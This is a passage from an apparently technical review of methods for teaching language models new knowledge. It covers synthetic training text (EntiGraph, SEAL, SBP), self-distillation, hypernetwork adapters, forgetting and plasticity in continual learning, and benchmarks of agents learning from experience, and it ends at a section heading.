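The lower limit assumes that a round teaches only the pair it picked. The upper limit also counts the other relations along the chain, which has a typical length of log V / log λ, or about 4.2 in the example. For the 100 entities, these limits imply that the model needs between 1,600 and 6,900 rounds to learn half of what is learnable.

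The exact curve is a mixture of exponentials, because the model learns some relations much sooner than others. Many chains run through a central character, so relations to that character come up early and often, while relations to a minor character may take thousands of rounds to appear. Accuracy therefore grows in three phases. At first, the model learns something new in nearly every round, and accuracy rises linearly. Later, the model already knows the common relations and the rest turn up less and less often, so each doubling of the text raises accuracy by about the same amount. Finally, accuracy levels off when the model knows every relation that a chain can reach.

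The curve fits the QuALITY results closely, but it has several adjustable parameters, and Yang's experiment ended before accuracy leveled off. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on up to 700 million tokens and found that EntiGraph and three other methods all leveled off below the accuracy of retrieval. This fits the toy model's third phase, but Han and colleagues suspect the cause was too much repetition in the synthetic documents, a factor the toy model doesn't include.

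### Whether GPT-4 did the work

GPT-4 wrote the training text, so the gain could come mostly from distilling GPT-4 rather than from the content of the books. P1 allows distillation, but the result would then be much less interesting.

GPT-4's memory of the books can't explain the gain, since GPT-4 scored 51.30% without access to their text and the model trained on its writing scored 56.22%. To test whether GPT-4's skill as a reader contributed, Yang had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is about as capable as the model being trained, write 334 million tokens instead. The trained model's accuracy was lower than with GPT-4's writing at every amount of text, but it rose at the same rate, was still rising at the end, and passed GPT-4's 51.30%. A better writer therefore helps, but most of the gain doesn't require one.

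The model that writes the text can also make things up. Yang and co-authors checked 150 random sentences from GPT-4's text against the articles. About 53% were subjective, such as interpretations of a theme. The articles supported 94% of the remaining 70 or so, leaving about four unsupported. With so small a sample, the true rate of support could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 99%. Yang expects more errors with harder material such as research papers, which the model may misunderstand.

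### SEAL

In EntiGraph, people decided what kind of study material the model should get. SEAL (Self-Adapting LLMs), which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues developed at MIT, trains the model to write better study material for itself. This material, which they call a self-edit, consists of text to train on, training settings, or both.

The method has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a model with weights θ reads a passage and writes a self-edit, and fine-tuning on the self-edit produces new weights:

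θ′ = SFT(θ, self-edit)

SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning. The model with weights θ′ then answers questions about the passage without access to it. In the outer loop, a self-edit gets a reward of 1 if it improved the answers and 0 if it didn't. The original model trains on the rewarded self-edits so that it writes more like them. In the experiment on passages, only the best of several self-edits got the reward.

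Each trial needs its own fine-tuning run, so the researchers used low-rank adapters (LoRA) to reduce the computation. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-32 adapter trains about 262,000 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. One round of the outer loop still took six hours on two H100 chips. It required 750 training runs, with three runs for each self-edit and five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The researchers did two rounds. They had first tried GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, but it was unstable.

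The passages came from SQuAD, a set of Wikipedia excerpts with questions. The model was instructed to list the implications of each passage, and its lists became more detailed with training.

| What the model trained on | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own implications, before RL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
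| The passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

When the model was trained on one passage at a time, most of its improvement over the untrained model came from writing implications of the passage, which added about 6 points, and from learning to write them well, which added about 7. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote slightly better study material for itself than GPT-4.1 did. With 200 passages, RL added only 2.8 points, and some of that gain could be due to chance, since the test had 974 questions.

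In a second experiment, the model adapted to puzzles from ARC, where a few examples show how one colored grid turns into another and the solver applies the same rule to a new grid. Here the self-edit was a set of choices from a menu. The model chose whether to create extra examples by rotating or flipping the grids, which learning rate to use, how many times to go through the data, and which tokens to train on. Llama 3.2 1B solved none of eight test puzzles from the examples alone. With five self-edits per puzzle, 8 of 40 led to the right answer before RL, and 29 of 40 did after RL. The researchers had picked only puzzles that could be solved with settings designed by people.

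Choosing a learning rate is a small step toward P3. As *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out, SEAL's self-edits can change only the data and the settings, and the rest of the procedure is fixed. SEAL also depends on people for its reward, because every training passage needs questions with known answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these questions too. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) notes that SEAL discards the adapted weights after each trial. RL training therefore makes the model better at writing self-edits but does not preserve the facts in the training passages. To retain new facts, someone has to apply a self-edit and keep the updated weights, and after several such updates the model begins to forget the earlier passages.

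SEAL's advantage also disappears with more text. Tang and colleagues compared several methods on the same 200 passages, with 120 million tokens of synthetic text for each. Their own method, SPA, just repeats seven fixed prompts, which ask for things like key concepts, a case study, a discussion between two readers, or a teacher's explanation.

| Method | Accuracy on SQuAD without the passages |
|---|---|
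| No training | 31.31% |
| SEAL | 74.23% |
| Paraphrase | 86.86% |
| Questions and answers | 89.63% |
| SPA | 91.27% |

With the passages in context, the same model scored 91.38%, so SPA had nearly closed the gap. SEAL did best when there was little text, but its self-edits were too similar for adding more to help. Its synthetic text could be compressed about 19-fold, compared with about 4-fold for SPA's. This could happen because SEAL's reward scored each self-edit separately, so training did not encourage variety across thousands of them.

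Paraphrase did surprisingly well here, given how poorly it did on QuALITY. One reason may be that each SQuAD answer is a phrase in a single passage, so the model doesn't need to connect distant facts. The synthetic text was also about 4,000 times as long as the SQuAD passages, while Yang stopped paraphrasing QuALITY at about 30 times the original length. On QuALITY, SPA scored 57.03% and EntiGraph 56.22%, a difference that could be chance. SPA did this with text written by a cheaper and weaker model than GPT-4 Turbo, which suggests that EntiGraph's entity graph isn't the only good way to get variety.

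### Learning to use what is stored

A model can have a fact in its weights and still fail to produce it when asked. Han and colleagues think this is why the older methods leveled off before matching retrieval. Their method trains on equal amounts of synthetic documents, which mainly supply facts, and synthetic questions with explained answers, which mainly give practice in recalling them. They also focus each document on a particular question, so that the documents cover more topics.

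To test this explanation, they trained a model on documents about the QuALITY stories together with questions about medical records. It did better on QuALITY than a model trained only on the documents, although the medical questions contained nothing about the stories. Questions about the stories worked better still, so questions evidently teach both facts and a general skill at recalling them.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B on QuALITY, medical records (LongHealth) and financial reports (FinanceBench), and compared them with untrained models that used retrieval.

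| Test and model | Training only | Retrieval only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, Llama | 68.2% | 65.3% | 69.7% |
| QuALITY, Qwen | 70.1% | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| LongHealth, Llama | 71.2% | 70.0% | 80.3% |
| LongHealth, Qwen | 76.7% | 73.7% | 82.3% |
| FinanceBench, Llama | 52.6% | 48.0% | 54.3% |
| FinanceBench, Qwen | 55.5% | 58.8% | 60.2% |

Training beat retrieval in five of the six cases, but the weights apparently didn't hold everything in the documents, because adding retrieval to the trained Llama model still raised its score on the medical records by 9 points. Part of the trained models' lead probably comes from practice at answering questions in general, which the untrained models didn't get. Larger models wrote the explained answers and the documents, so some of that skill may have come from them. Han and colleagues estimate that smaller models need more synthetic text to match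 retrieval on QuALITY. A model with 1.7 billion parameters would need about 800 times the length of the source, compared with about 100 times for one with 14 billion.

Other methods more explicitly separate storing knowledge from using it. *Inject, Align, Recover* (2026) trains a model to reconstruct the documents, then to answer questions about them, and then merges its weights with the original model's to restore general ability. *DKL* (2026) adds documents to a model that already follows instructions without repeating its instruction tuning, and needs much less synthetic text than the methods it was compared with. In *Data Quality over Capacity* (2026), adapters trained on 1 to 99 documents answered questions better than a simple keyword-based retrieval system.

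### Teaching itself with the book open

A model usually answers better with a document in its context than without. Self-distillation uses this difference as the training signal. Two copies of the same model get the same question, but only one of them, the teacher, can see the document. Training then changes the other copy, the student, so that its predictions match the teacher's. For each token of an answer, the loss is

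loss = Σ T(w) · log(T(w) / S(w))

where T(w) and S(w) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to a possible next token w, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. It is zero when the two agree completely. No stronger model is involved, since the teacher's only advantage is the open document.

It is hard to decide whether the teacher or the student should write the practice answers. If the teacher writes them, the student learns quickly but practices on sentences it wouldn't have started itself. If the student writes them, its answers soon become vague, and the document has little effect on how a vague, half-finished sentence should continue. In *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that, on chemistry questions, the loss was 17 times smaller after the 512th token of the student's answers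 than near the start.

In their method, the student writes, but the teacher supplies the next token whenever their predictions differ by more than a set threshold. For example, an untrained student asked about a company's marketing team starts on a generic description. The teacher has been given the name of the person who leads the team, so it supplies the word where the two answers would diverge, and the student continues from there. Compared with letting the student write everything, this used 48% fewer training tokens on a fictional company memo, 38% fewer on recent Wikipedia articles and 69% fewer on the chemistry questions. Accuracy was 1.35 points lower on the memo and practically the same on the other two. The method also caused less forgetting in a separate test.

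### Generating the weight change directly

All of these methods need a new training run for each new body of text. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) avoids this by training a second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce the adapter. The base model reads a document, and the hypernetwork converts the resulting activations in each layer into a LoRA adapter in one pass. Its training objective resembles self-distillation, in that a model with the adapter should answer as the base model would with the document in context. Training the hypernetwork takes a lot of compute, but it happens only once, and afterwards a new document needs no gradient descent.

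Doc-to-LoRA worked with base models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion. They trained the hypernetwork mostly on small models and then moved it to the large one, replacing only thin layers at its input and output. The hypernetwork processes a document in chunks, and each chunk adds a block to the adapter, so longer documents get larger adapters. On new documents, the adapted model's top prediction for the next token was correct 84.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% for the base model. The test supplied the correct preceding tokens at every step, so it measured how well the model predicts a text, which is easier than answering questions about it. The documents also had at most 4,096 tokens, fewer than an average QuALITY article.

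These systems never change the base model. They write each document into the weights of a separate adapter, so a system with thousands of documents still has to look up which adapters to load for a given question. *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (2026) tested adapters that each held part of a large network of facts. The model could recall the facts when the right adapter was loaded, but the question alone was not enough to find that adapter.

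## Learning repeatedly without forgetting

A system that keeps each document in its own adapter never overwrites the base model, but it has to find the right adapter for each question. Writing everything into one set of weights avoids that search, but each update can damage what earlier updates stored. To meet P1, a system must keep acquiring knowledge without losing what it had, so a method that works for one update could still fail on the tenth.

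### How a network forgets

A network uses the same weights for many things, and training on new data adjusts them using only that data. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b. An old task has the loss (a − 1)², which is zero when a = 1. A new task has the loss (a + b − 3)², which is zero when a + b = 3. The network has learned the old task and starts at a = 1 and b = 0.

Gradient descent on the new task raises both weights equally, since they have the same effect on the sum, and stops at a = 2 and b = 1. The new task's loss is now 0, but the old task's loss has risen from 0 to 1. Setting a = 1 and b = 2 would have solved both tasks, but training didn't favor that solution because the old task's loss wasn't part of the calculation.

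Larger models seem to forget less, according to *Never Stop Learning*, a survey that Chen wrote partly with AI. One likely reason is that they have more spare weights like b. Chen describes the goal of continual learning as minimizing the loss on new data while keeping the loss on old data below some limit ε. P1 has no such limit, so anyone who tests it has to choose one.

Some forgetting is also desirable. If the Orion gets a new captain, the model should stop giving the old captain's name. P1 applies to "existing capabilities", and an outdated fact is hardly a capability, but the change would count as forgetting on a simple test of old answers.

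### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also lose plasticity, meaning it becomes slower to learn anything new. This is separate from forgetting, since a network could forget every old task and still learn each new one quickly. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained an image network on a long series of small tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart, and measured only how well it learned the current one. Accuracy fell from about 89% on early tasks to about 77% on the 2,000th, roughly what a simple linear model achieves.

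The decline happens partly because some units stop responding to any input. Gradient descent changes a weight only if the change would affect the output, so a unit that always outputs zero never recovers. Weights also tend to grow during training, so a step of the same size changes them proportionally less. Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the decline by regularly resetting a few of the least-used units to new random values.

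The networks in these experiments were small and went through thousands of tasks. A language model that gets a few dozen updates may never reach this stage, but a system meant to keep learning for years might.

### Measuring both problems

The standard way to measure forgetting is to test the model on every task after every update and put the scores in a matrix. In the invented example below, a model learns three sets of documents, A, B and C, one after another. The last column shows its scores on a general test unrelated to the documents.

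| Tested after | A | B | C | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 35% | 35% | 35% | 65% |
| Update 1, on A | 60% | 35% | 35% | 64% |
| Update 2, on B | 52% | 58% | 36% | 62% |
| Update 3, on C | 47% | 50% | 50% | 61% |

For each set except the last, forgetting is the best score the model ever had minus its final score. Average forgetting over T updates is then

average forgetting = (1 / (T − 1)) · Σ (best earlier score on j − final score on j)

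where the sum runs over sets 1 to T − 1. The model lost 60 − 47 = 13 points on A and 58 − 50 = 8 points on B, so average forgetting is 10.5 points. C doesn't count because the model hasn't had time to forget it. The general score fell by 4 points, which the formula leaves out, although P1 is at least as much about general ability as about earlier documents.

Comparing the loss with the earlier gain also helps, because a model that learned almost nothing would have almost nothing to forget and would do well if judged only by average forgetting. Update 1 added 25 points on A, and only 12 of them were left at the end.

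The same matrix can show a loss of plasticity. Training added 25 points on A, 23 on B and 14 on C. C might just be harder, so a fair test would also train a fresh copy of the original model on C. If the fresh copy gained 24 points, the earlier updates must have made the model worse at learning.

### Replay and penalties

Replay mixes older training data into the new training, so training again takes the old loss into account. In the example with two weights, training on both tasks together gives a = 1 and b = 2, which solves both. Replay is simple and works with any network, but it requires the old data or a good substitute. Yang replayed text from RedPajama, a public collection, as a substitute for Llama 3's pretraining data.

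Replay gets harder as updates accumulate, because the system has to preserve what it learned from every earlier set of documents as well as its original abilities. If it replays all of the sets in full, the tenth update takes about ten times as much training as the first. If it limits replay to 10% of training, ten earlier sets get at most 1% each.

Penalties protect old knowledge without keeping the old data. The best-known method, elastic weight consolidation, dates from 2017 and works in three steps:

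1. After the model has learned the old task, save the value θ*ᵢ of every weight.
2. Estimate each weight's importance Fᵢ from how strongly a small change to it would affect the probabilities the model gives to the old answers.
3. Train on the new task with an added penalty for moving important weights.

The loss in the third step is

loss = new loss + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

In the example with two weights, the old task doesn't depend on b, so b has zero importance and can move freely. The penalty holds a near 1, and training again ends at a = 1 and b = 2. The number λ sets the penalty's strength. If λ is too low, the model forgets, and if it is too high, the model can't learn. Chen calls this the stability-plasticity dilemma.

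The method stores two extra numbers for every weight, its saved value and its importance, which adds 16 billion numbers for a language model with 8 billion weights. It also treats each weight's importance as independent of the others, although weights in a real network jointly affect the output.

### Changing only a few weights

Another approach is to leave most weights unchanged. Training only b in the example would have solved the new task without affecting the old one. In a real network, it is hard to find weights that can encode the new knowledge and that the old abilities don't depend on.

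*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) uses models with memory layers, which make it easier to find the weights used mainly for the new text. A memory layer is a large table of slots, and the model reads only a few of them for each token. The method trains only the slots that the model reads often for the new text but rarely for ordinary pretraining text, so the slots it reads for nearly all text stay unchanged.

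The researchers taught models new facts in three ways and then retested them on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions people typed into Google. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

| Training method | Drop in F1 on NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|
| All weights | 89% |
| LoRA adapter | 71% |
| Selected memory slots | 11% |

The model with memory slots learned as much of the new material as the others. The result for LoRA is surprising because an adapter trains only a small number of weights. But those weights act on every token, including tokens in questions unrelated to the new facts. How often the old abilities use the changed weights seems to matter more than how many weights change.

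Most existing models don't have memory layers, so *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to pretrained models. These models learned quickly with minimal forgetting, while models with all their weights trained learned little and became much worse at GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The researchers also tried a second way of choosing memory slots, which kept old abilities better when the new material gave only a weak signal, but no single choice was best for every task.

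### Training on the model's own outputs

The source of the training text also affects forgetting. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that RL, which trains on text the model itself generates, disturbed general ability less than supervised fine-tuning did. *RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) offers an explanation. In its experiments, forgetting depended mainly on how much the model's outputs on the new task differed from the original model's after training. RL tends to find a solution close to the original model.

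Suppose a model answers a question with "The answer is 12" 40% of the time, with just "12" 10% of the time, and wrongly the other half of the time. A verifier accepts both correct forms. Ideally, RL shifts probability from the wrong answers to the correct forms in proportion to their original shares, so they end up at 80% and 20%. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that always read "12" pushes the model toward giving that form 100% of the time. Both methods make the model always right, but supervised fine-tuning also removes its usual way of answering.

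KL divergence, the loss formula from self-distillation, can measure how far each model has moved from the original. Replacing the teacher's probabilities with the new model's and the student's with the original model's gives ln 2 (about 0.69) for RL and ln 10 (about 2.30) for supervised fine-tuning.

RL isn't much help with new facts, though. A model that has never read about the Orion could guess the captain's name thousands of times without earning a reward. Self-distillation avoids this problem because the teacher can see the document, while the student can still practice on its own sentences. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues put a worked example in a model's context and used that model to teach the same model without the example. One model learned several skills in sequence this way without getting worse at the earlier ones. Distillation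 has more trouble when a new fact has to replace an old one.

### What Yang's experiment shows

When Yang trained Llama 3 8B on the QuALITY books, about one batch in ten was replay data. Yang also used a low peak learning rate, which limits how far the weights can move.

The chapter and its appendix contain no test of whether this worked. Yang tested the model on questions about the source texts and on summaries of them, but didn't compare it with the original Llama 3 on general benchmarks. Yang opens the next chapter of the thesis by saying that the model's underlying capability, as measured by pretraining perplexity, "remained unchanged", but gives no figures. For the model trained on the raw articles, Yang chose the replay rate by its effect on QuALITY accuracy, so even there the aim was to improve performance on the new task.

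The appendix does contain a hint of forgetting. Each test prompt included five worked examples, and the model was supposed to end its answer in the same format. Yang notes that models sometimes failed to do this, "particularly the continually pretrained model". The evaluation sampled 64 answers to each question, discarded any in the wrong format, and picked one of the rest at random. On the Coursera lectures, models trained on only a few million tokens made so many format errors that Yang left them out of the results. These exclusions were reasonable for measuring knowledge of the lectures, but following a pattern in the prompt is an ability the model had before this training. Comparing the share of discarded answers before and after training would have been an easy way to measure how much of that ability it had lost.

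Yang tested the instruction-tuned model on AlpacaEval, which measures how well a model follows general instructions. Tuning raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 0% to 6.25%, close to Llama 2 Chat 13B's 7.7%, so it evidently worked. But the result doesn't show how much, if at all, continued pretraining weakened this ability, because there is no comparison with the original Llama 3 after the same tuning.

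Tang and colleagues did run general benchmarks after training on the same amount of synthetic text about QuALITY, and they reported lower scores with EntiGraph. But their usual peak learning rate was six times Yang's, so the scores of Yang's own model may have dropped less.

One update would leave most of the matrix empty, even with perfect general scores. It can show that a model learned something and whether its original abilities survived, but not whether the model still knows the first set of books after studying a second, or whether it learns a tenth set as easily as the first. Yang trained the model on all 265 QuALITY texts in the same run, so it never had to keep one while learning another. The Coursera experiment started again from the original Llama 3. Training the QuALITY model on the Coursera lectures and then repeating the QuALITY test would have given the thesis a small test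 of "continues to acquire".

### SEAL over successive updates

Zweiger and colleagues ran a test of this kind with SEAL. The model received a stream of passages and wrote a self-edit for each one, and this time the researchers kept the updated weights from one passage to the next. After every update, they tested the model again on all the earlier passages, which gave them a matrix like the one above.

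Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined as updates accumulated, but the model didn't collapse and still retained some knowledge of them after several updates. SEAL had no protection against forgetting, since it rewarded self-edits only for improving answers about the current passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest also penalizing self-edits that harm earlier answers. This would fit SEAL well, because the model could then learn to write study material that causes less forgetting, but every trial would need more testing.

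### How current systems learn from experience

The strongest current systems learn on the job mostly through their context and notes, without changing their weights. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how well this works. It has six series of 12 to 120 related tasks each, and every series has some hidden structure that helps with later tasks once a system finds it.

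In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon reviews. The tables and columns have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it gets a higher score for using fewer. An agent that remembers how the database works should soon need very few. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

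A strong model could score well on all this without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore also run each system without memory of earlier tasks. They calculate gain much as SelfImprove-Bench does, but with the score without memory as the baseline and the maximum possible score as the upper limit.

If a system scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, it has gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, or 25%. The best system's average gain was about the same.

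| How the system remembers | Gain with GPT-5.4 | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the whole conversation in context | 20.1% | 25.4% |
| Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves relevant ones | 20.2% | Not tested |
| A coding agent that compresses old context (Codex or Claude Code) | 14.6% | 23.9% |
| Keeps its own notepad | 7.8% | 18.2% |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook of advice | 8.6% | Not tested |

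Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the full conversation beats dedicated memory systems. It did beat the notepad and ACE, and ACE cost more than three times as much to run, but Mem0 tied with it on the same model. The margins of error are wide, at about 9 points either way for GPT-5.4 with the full conversation. On Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, where the figures differ slightly, Mem0's gain is 3.5 points higher than the full conversation's.

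The researchers also split the gain into two parts. Stability is the gain on the first task after the conditions change, when only older knowledge can help, and plasticity is the gain on the tasks that follow. Sonnet with a notepad was the most stable but adapted less well to new information. GPT-5.4 with the full conversation had almost no stability, so nearly all its gain came from learning each set of conditions from scratch. A system can evidently face a trade-off between stability and plasticity even when its weights never change.

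Many failures were the opposite of forgetting. Agents formed a wrong belief early and kept it even when feedback showed their answers were wrong. Medical experts had confirmed that a series on patient survival contained something to learn, but no system learned it. The agents seemed to follow misleading correlations instead.

These results are from models released between December 2025 and April 2026, and the leaderboard still had no newer ones in late November. More recent evidence comes from Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), in which three leading models played Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times while taking notes. The game is obscure enough that they had probably not learned it in training. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below an expert's 20 out of 21 objectives.

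Epoch then began comparing each model's best result after eight practice games with its best result without practice. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, results with practice were at first the same or worse. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was completing 5 more objectives with practice in one version of the test, and other leading models 2 to 3 more. Epoch also found that more capable models took better notes. Everything these models learned was in their notes and context, and their weights did not change during the games.

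## Generating training text without a stronger teacher

P1 allows training text from any source, so GPT-4 could write the study material in the EntiGraph experiment. For P2, Yang bans stronger teachers because the improvement would otherwise come from the teacher rather than the system.

Copying a teacher also stops helping once the student catches up. Yang cites earlier findings that text from a teacher can be up to seven times as effective as real text, but that the student's performance soon converges to the teacher's. *SERA* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, concludes that this kind of synthetic data may not be enough to improve the best model, because it has no stronger teacher. Most teachers also bring in extra human work, because people wrote the instructions and preference judgments used to train them.

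Yang therefore asks whether a model with only a fixed collection of documents can write text that makes a new model better. The obvious alternative is to train on the same documents again. In 2023, Muennighoff and others found that training on a text up to four times is almost as good as training on fresh text, and that the benefit of repetition shrinks rapidly after about 40 passes. According to Yang, developers working at the largest scale already have more computing power than good unique text to use it on.

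### How Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining works

Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately. If p_θ(d) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to a document d, pretraining looks for the weights that maximize

Σ log p_θ(d)

where the sum runs over all documents in the collection. Nothing in this sum connects one document to another. But the paper that introduced the Transformer has a lot in common with a program that implements it, and a Harry Potter book has a lot in common with its screenplay.

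Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining (SBP) turns such connections into training text. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, first tested it on a model with 3 billion parameters (3B). The later conference paper and the thesis add a 6B model. The procedure has five steps:

1. Pretrain a model on the collection in the usual way.
2. Find pairs of similar documents. An embedding model converts each document into a vector of 1,024 numbers with length 1, so that documents on similar subjects get similar vectors. The inner product ⟨d₁, d₂⟩ then measures how similar two documents are. For each document, the software finds the 200 nearest others and keeps those with ⟨d₁, d₂⟩ > 0.75. It discards a pair if any run of 13 tokens appears in both documents, since the model would otherwise learn to copy.
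3. Train the pretrained model further to write the second document of a pair when given the first, by maximizing Σ log p_θ(d₂ | d₁) over all pairs. The result is called the synthesizer.
4. Pick a document at random from the whole collection, have the synthesizer write a related one, and repeat this until there are billions of tokens of new text.
5. Pretrain a new model from scratch on the real and synthetic documents together.

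A document can belong to many pairs, so in step 3 the synthesizer gets several different texts that could follow from the same document, which encourages variety. Unlike EntiGraph, the method doesn't depend on people writing prompts that explain what a related document should look like.

In one of Yang's examples, the starting document is a forum post by someone looking for good coffee houses in San Diego. The writer likes Caffe Calabria best and says Café Lestat uses good beans but doesn't know how to make excellent espresso. The synthesizer used this post to write an essay called "Coffee = Love", mostly about espresso machines and beans. On another attempt, it wrote a promotional piece comparing San Diego's coffee scene with New York's. Neither text paraphrases the post, and the second contradicts it by calling Café Lestat the best in the city and praising its baristas.

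### The comparison and its results

The real text came from DCLM, a public collection of web pages. After removing duplicates and long documents, Yang had 482 billion tokens. Each experiment compared three models that trained on the same total number of tokens:

- The baseline repeated a fixed set of human documents 20 times.
- The SBP model used the same human documents, but synthetic documents replaced some of the repetitions. It saw each synthetic document only once.
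- The oracle had access to as much fresh human text as possible, up to 20 times more than the other two.

The accuracy figures below are averages over six question-answering benchmarks.

| | 3B, short run | 3B, long run | 6B, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training tokens | 200 billion | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Unique human tokens for baseline and SBP | 10 billion | 50 billion | 50 billion |
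| Synthetic tokens for SBP | 75 billion | 125 billion | 250 billion |
| Baseline accuracy | 47.66% | 55.35% | 58.29% |
| Gain from SBP, in points | 2.32 | 0.84 | 1.32 |
| Gain from the oracle, in points | 5.54 | 1.73 | 2.26 |
| SBP's share of the oracle's gain | 42% | 48% | 58% |

The oracle had a full 20 times more unique text only in the short run. Yang didn't have a trillion unique tokens, so in the long runs the oracle trained on all 482 billion available tokens about twice. The repetition probably made little difference. In a smaller check, a model trained twice on 200 billion tokens averaged 53.57%, and one trained once on 400 billion tokens averaged 53.65%.

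In all three experiments, SBP improved all six accuracy scores and lowered perplexity on three other tests. This consistency is better evidence than the size of the gains, because individual benchmarks are noisy. In the check above, the two models had nearly the same average score but differed by more than 5 points on WebQS, a set of factual questions.

WebQS also accounts for almost half of SBP's total gain with the 6B model. Without it, SBP's shares of the oracle's gain are about 45%, 45% and 49%, so most of the apparent advantage for larger models disappears. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* that the results demonstrate favorable scaling with model size. The thesis says only that SBP "may scale favorably", which fits the evidence better.

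The perplexity results are also weaker than the thesis's introduction suggests. Yang writes there that SBP improves perplexity and closes up to 60% of the gap to the oracle, but the 60% comes from the accuracy scores. On OpenWebText2, a collection of ordinary web text, SBP lowered perplexity by 0.53 in the short run, about half of the oracle's 1.02. In the long runs, it achieved 17% of the oracle's reduction with the 3B model (0.02 of 0.12) and 29% with the 6B model (0.06 of 0.21). Yang considers perplexity the most basic measure of a language model's capability, so these figures matter at least as much as the averages in the table.

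Yang tried several amounts of synthetic text and chose the best using the same benchmarks, which slightly favors SBP. In the short run, most accuracy scores peaked at around 75 billion synthetic tokens and were no higher at 100 billion. The best mixture always contained more real text than synthetic text.

### Mistakes in the synthetic text

The synthetic text helped even though it contained many errors. Yang had a language model check samples of the documents.

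| Documents from | With a factual error | Unrelated to the original | Nearly a copy of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, short run | 15.1% | 25.6% | 0.1% |
| 3B, long run | 8.7% | 7.8% | 0.9% |
| 6B, long run | 6.5% | 6.0% | 0.3% |
| Real text | 1.8% | Not applicable | Not applicable |

In one synthetic news story, Chelsea is about to sell the footballer Cesc Fàbregas to Arsenal. In reality he went from Arsenal to Barcelona and later to Chelsea.

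The error rates count all documents, including opinions and diaries that contain nothing to verify, which make up about a third of both the real and the synthetic text. Among documents the checker could verify, about 23% of the short run's had an error, compared with less than 3% of the real ones. More human text and a larger model both reduced the errors, but even the 6B synthesizer made errors more than three times as often as the human writers.

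### Why related documents might teach something new

The synthesizer has seen nothing about the world beyond the documents in its training, so it isn't obvious why its writing should help. Yang's explanation treats each document as the expression of some underlying concept c, such as "transformer neural network". A concept comes up with probability P(c), and someone then writes a document about it with probability P(d | c). Ordinary pretraining learns how likely each document is overall:

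P(d) = ∫ P(d | c) P(c) dc

The integral adds up the probabilities over all possible concepts. The synthesizer has to learn something else:

P(d₂ | d₁) = ∫ P(d₂ | c) P(c | d₁) dc

The new part is P(c | d₁), the probability of each concept given the first document. This is a Bayesian inference from a text to the concept behind it. The formula assumes that both documents in a pair come from the same concept and that, once the concept is known, the first document gives no further information about the second.

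Suppose there are 1,000 equally common concepts, and each has 10 equally likely documents that belong to no other concept. Without context, a model can give each document a probability of only 1 in 10,000, for a loss of about 9.2. If the model has just read the Transformer paper and recognizes its concept, it can give the matching program a probability of 1 in 10, for a loss of about 2.3. Training on pairs therefore rewards the model for working out the concept, which training on separate documents does not do.

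The synthesizer then writes documents that reflect what it has learned, and the new model trains on them. Yang describes this as a form of self-distillation, in which a model becomes a better teacher by doing a harder task. It helps only because transformers are bad at connecting things they have read separately, the same weakness that causes the reversal curse. Yang points out that a network could conceivably make these connections by itself, and such a network would presumably gain little from SBP.

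The evidence for the concept account is limited. Yang asked a language model to name the concept behind each pair of original and synthetic documents, and its answers were plausible. For example, it linked an article about Twitter's impact on journalism to a guide to making money on Twitter. But Yang told the model in the prompt that the second document came from a concept in the first, so it would probably have named a concept for most pairs.

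In a more useful test, Yang trained another synthesizer on random pairs. Its documents had an average similarity of 0.32 to the originals, compared with 0.66 for the normal synthesizer. So the normal synthesizer learns to stay on topic from its pairs. Yang doesn't report the performance of a model pretrained on the random synthesizer's text, which would have shown whether staying on topic causes the improvement.

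*WRAP++* (2026) provides some indirect support. It uses hyperlinks to find pairs of related Wikipedia articles, and a language model then writes questions and answers that combine facts from both. This produced 80 billion tokens. Pairing articles at random was hardly better than using single articles, because the model made up connections between unrelated texts.

### Whether SBP meets P2

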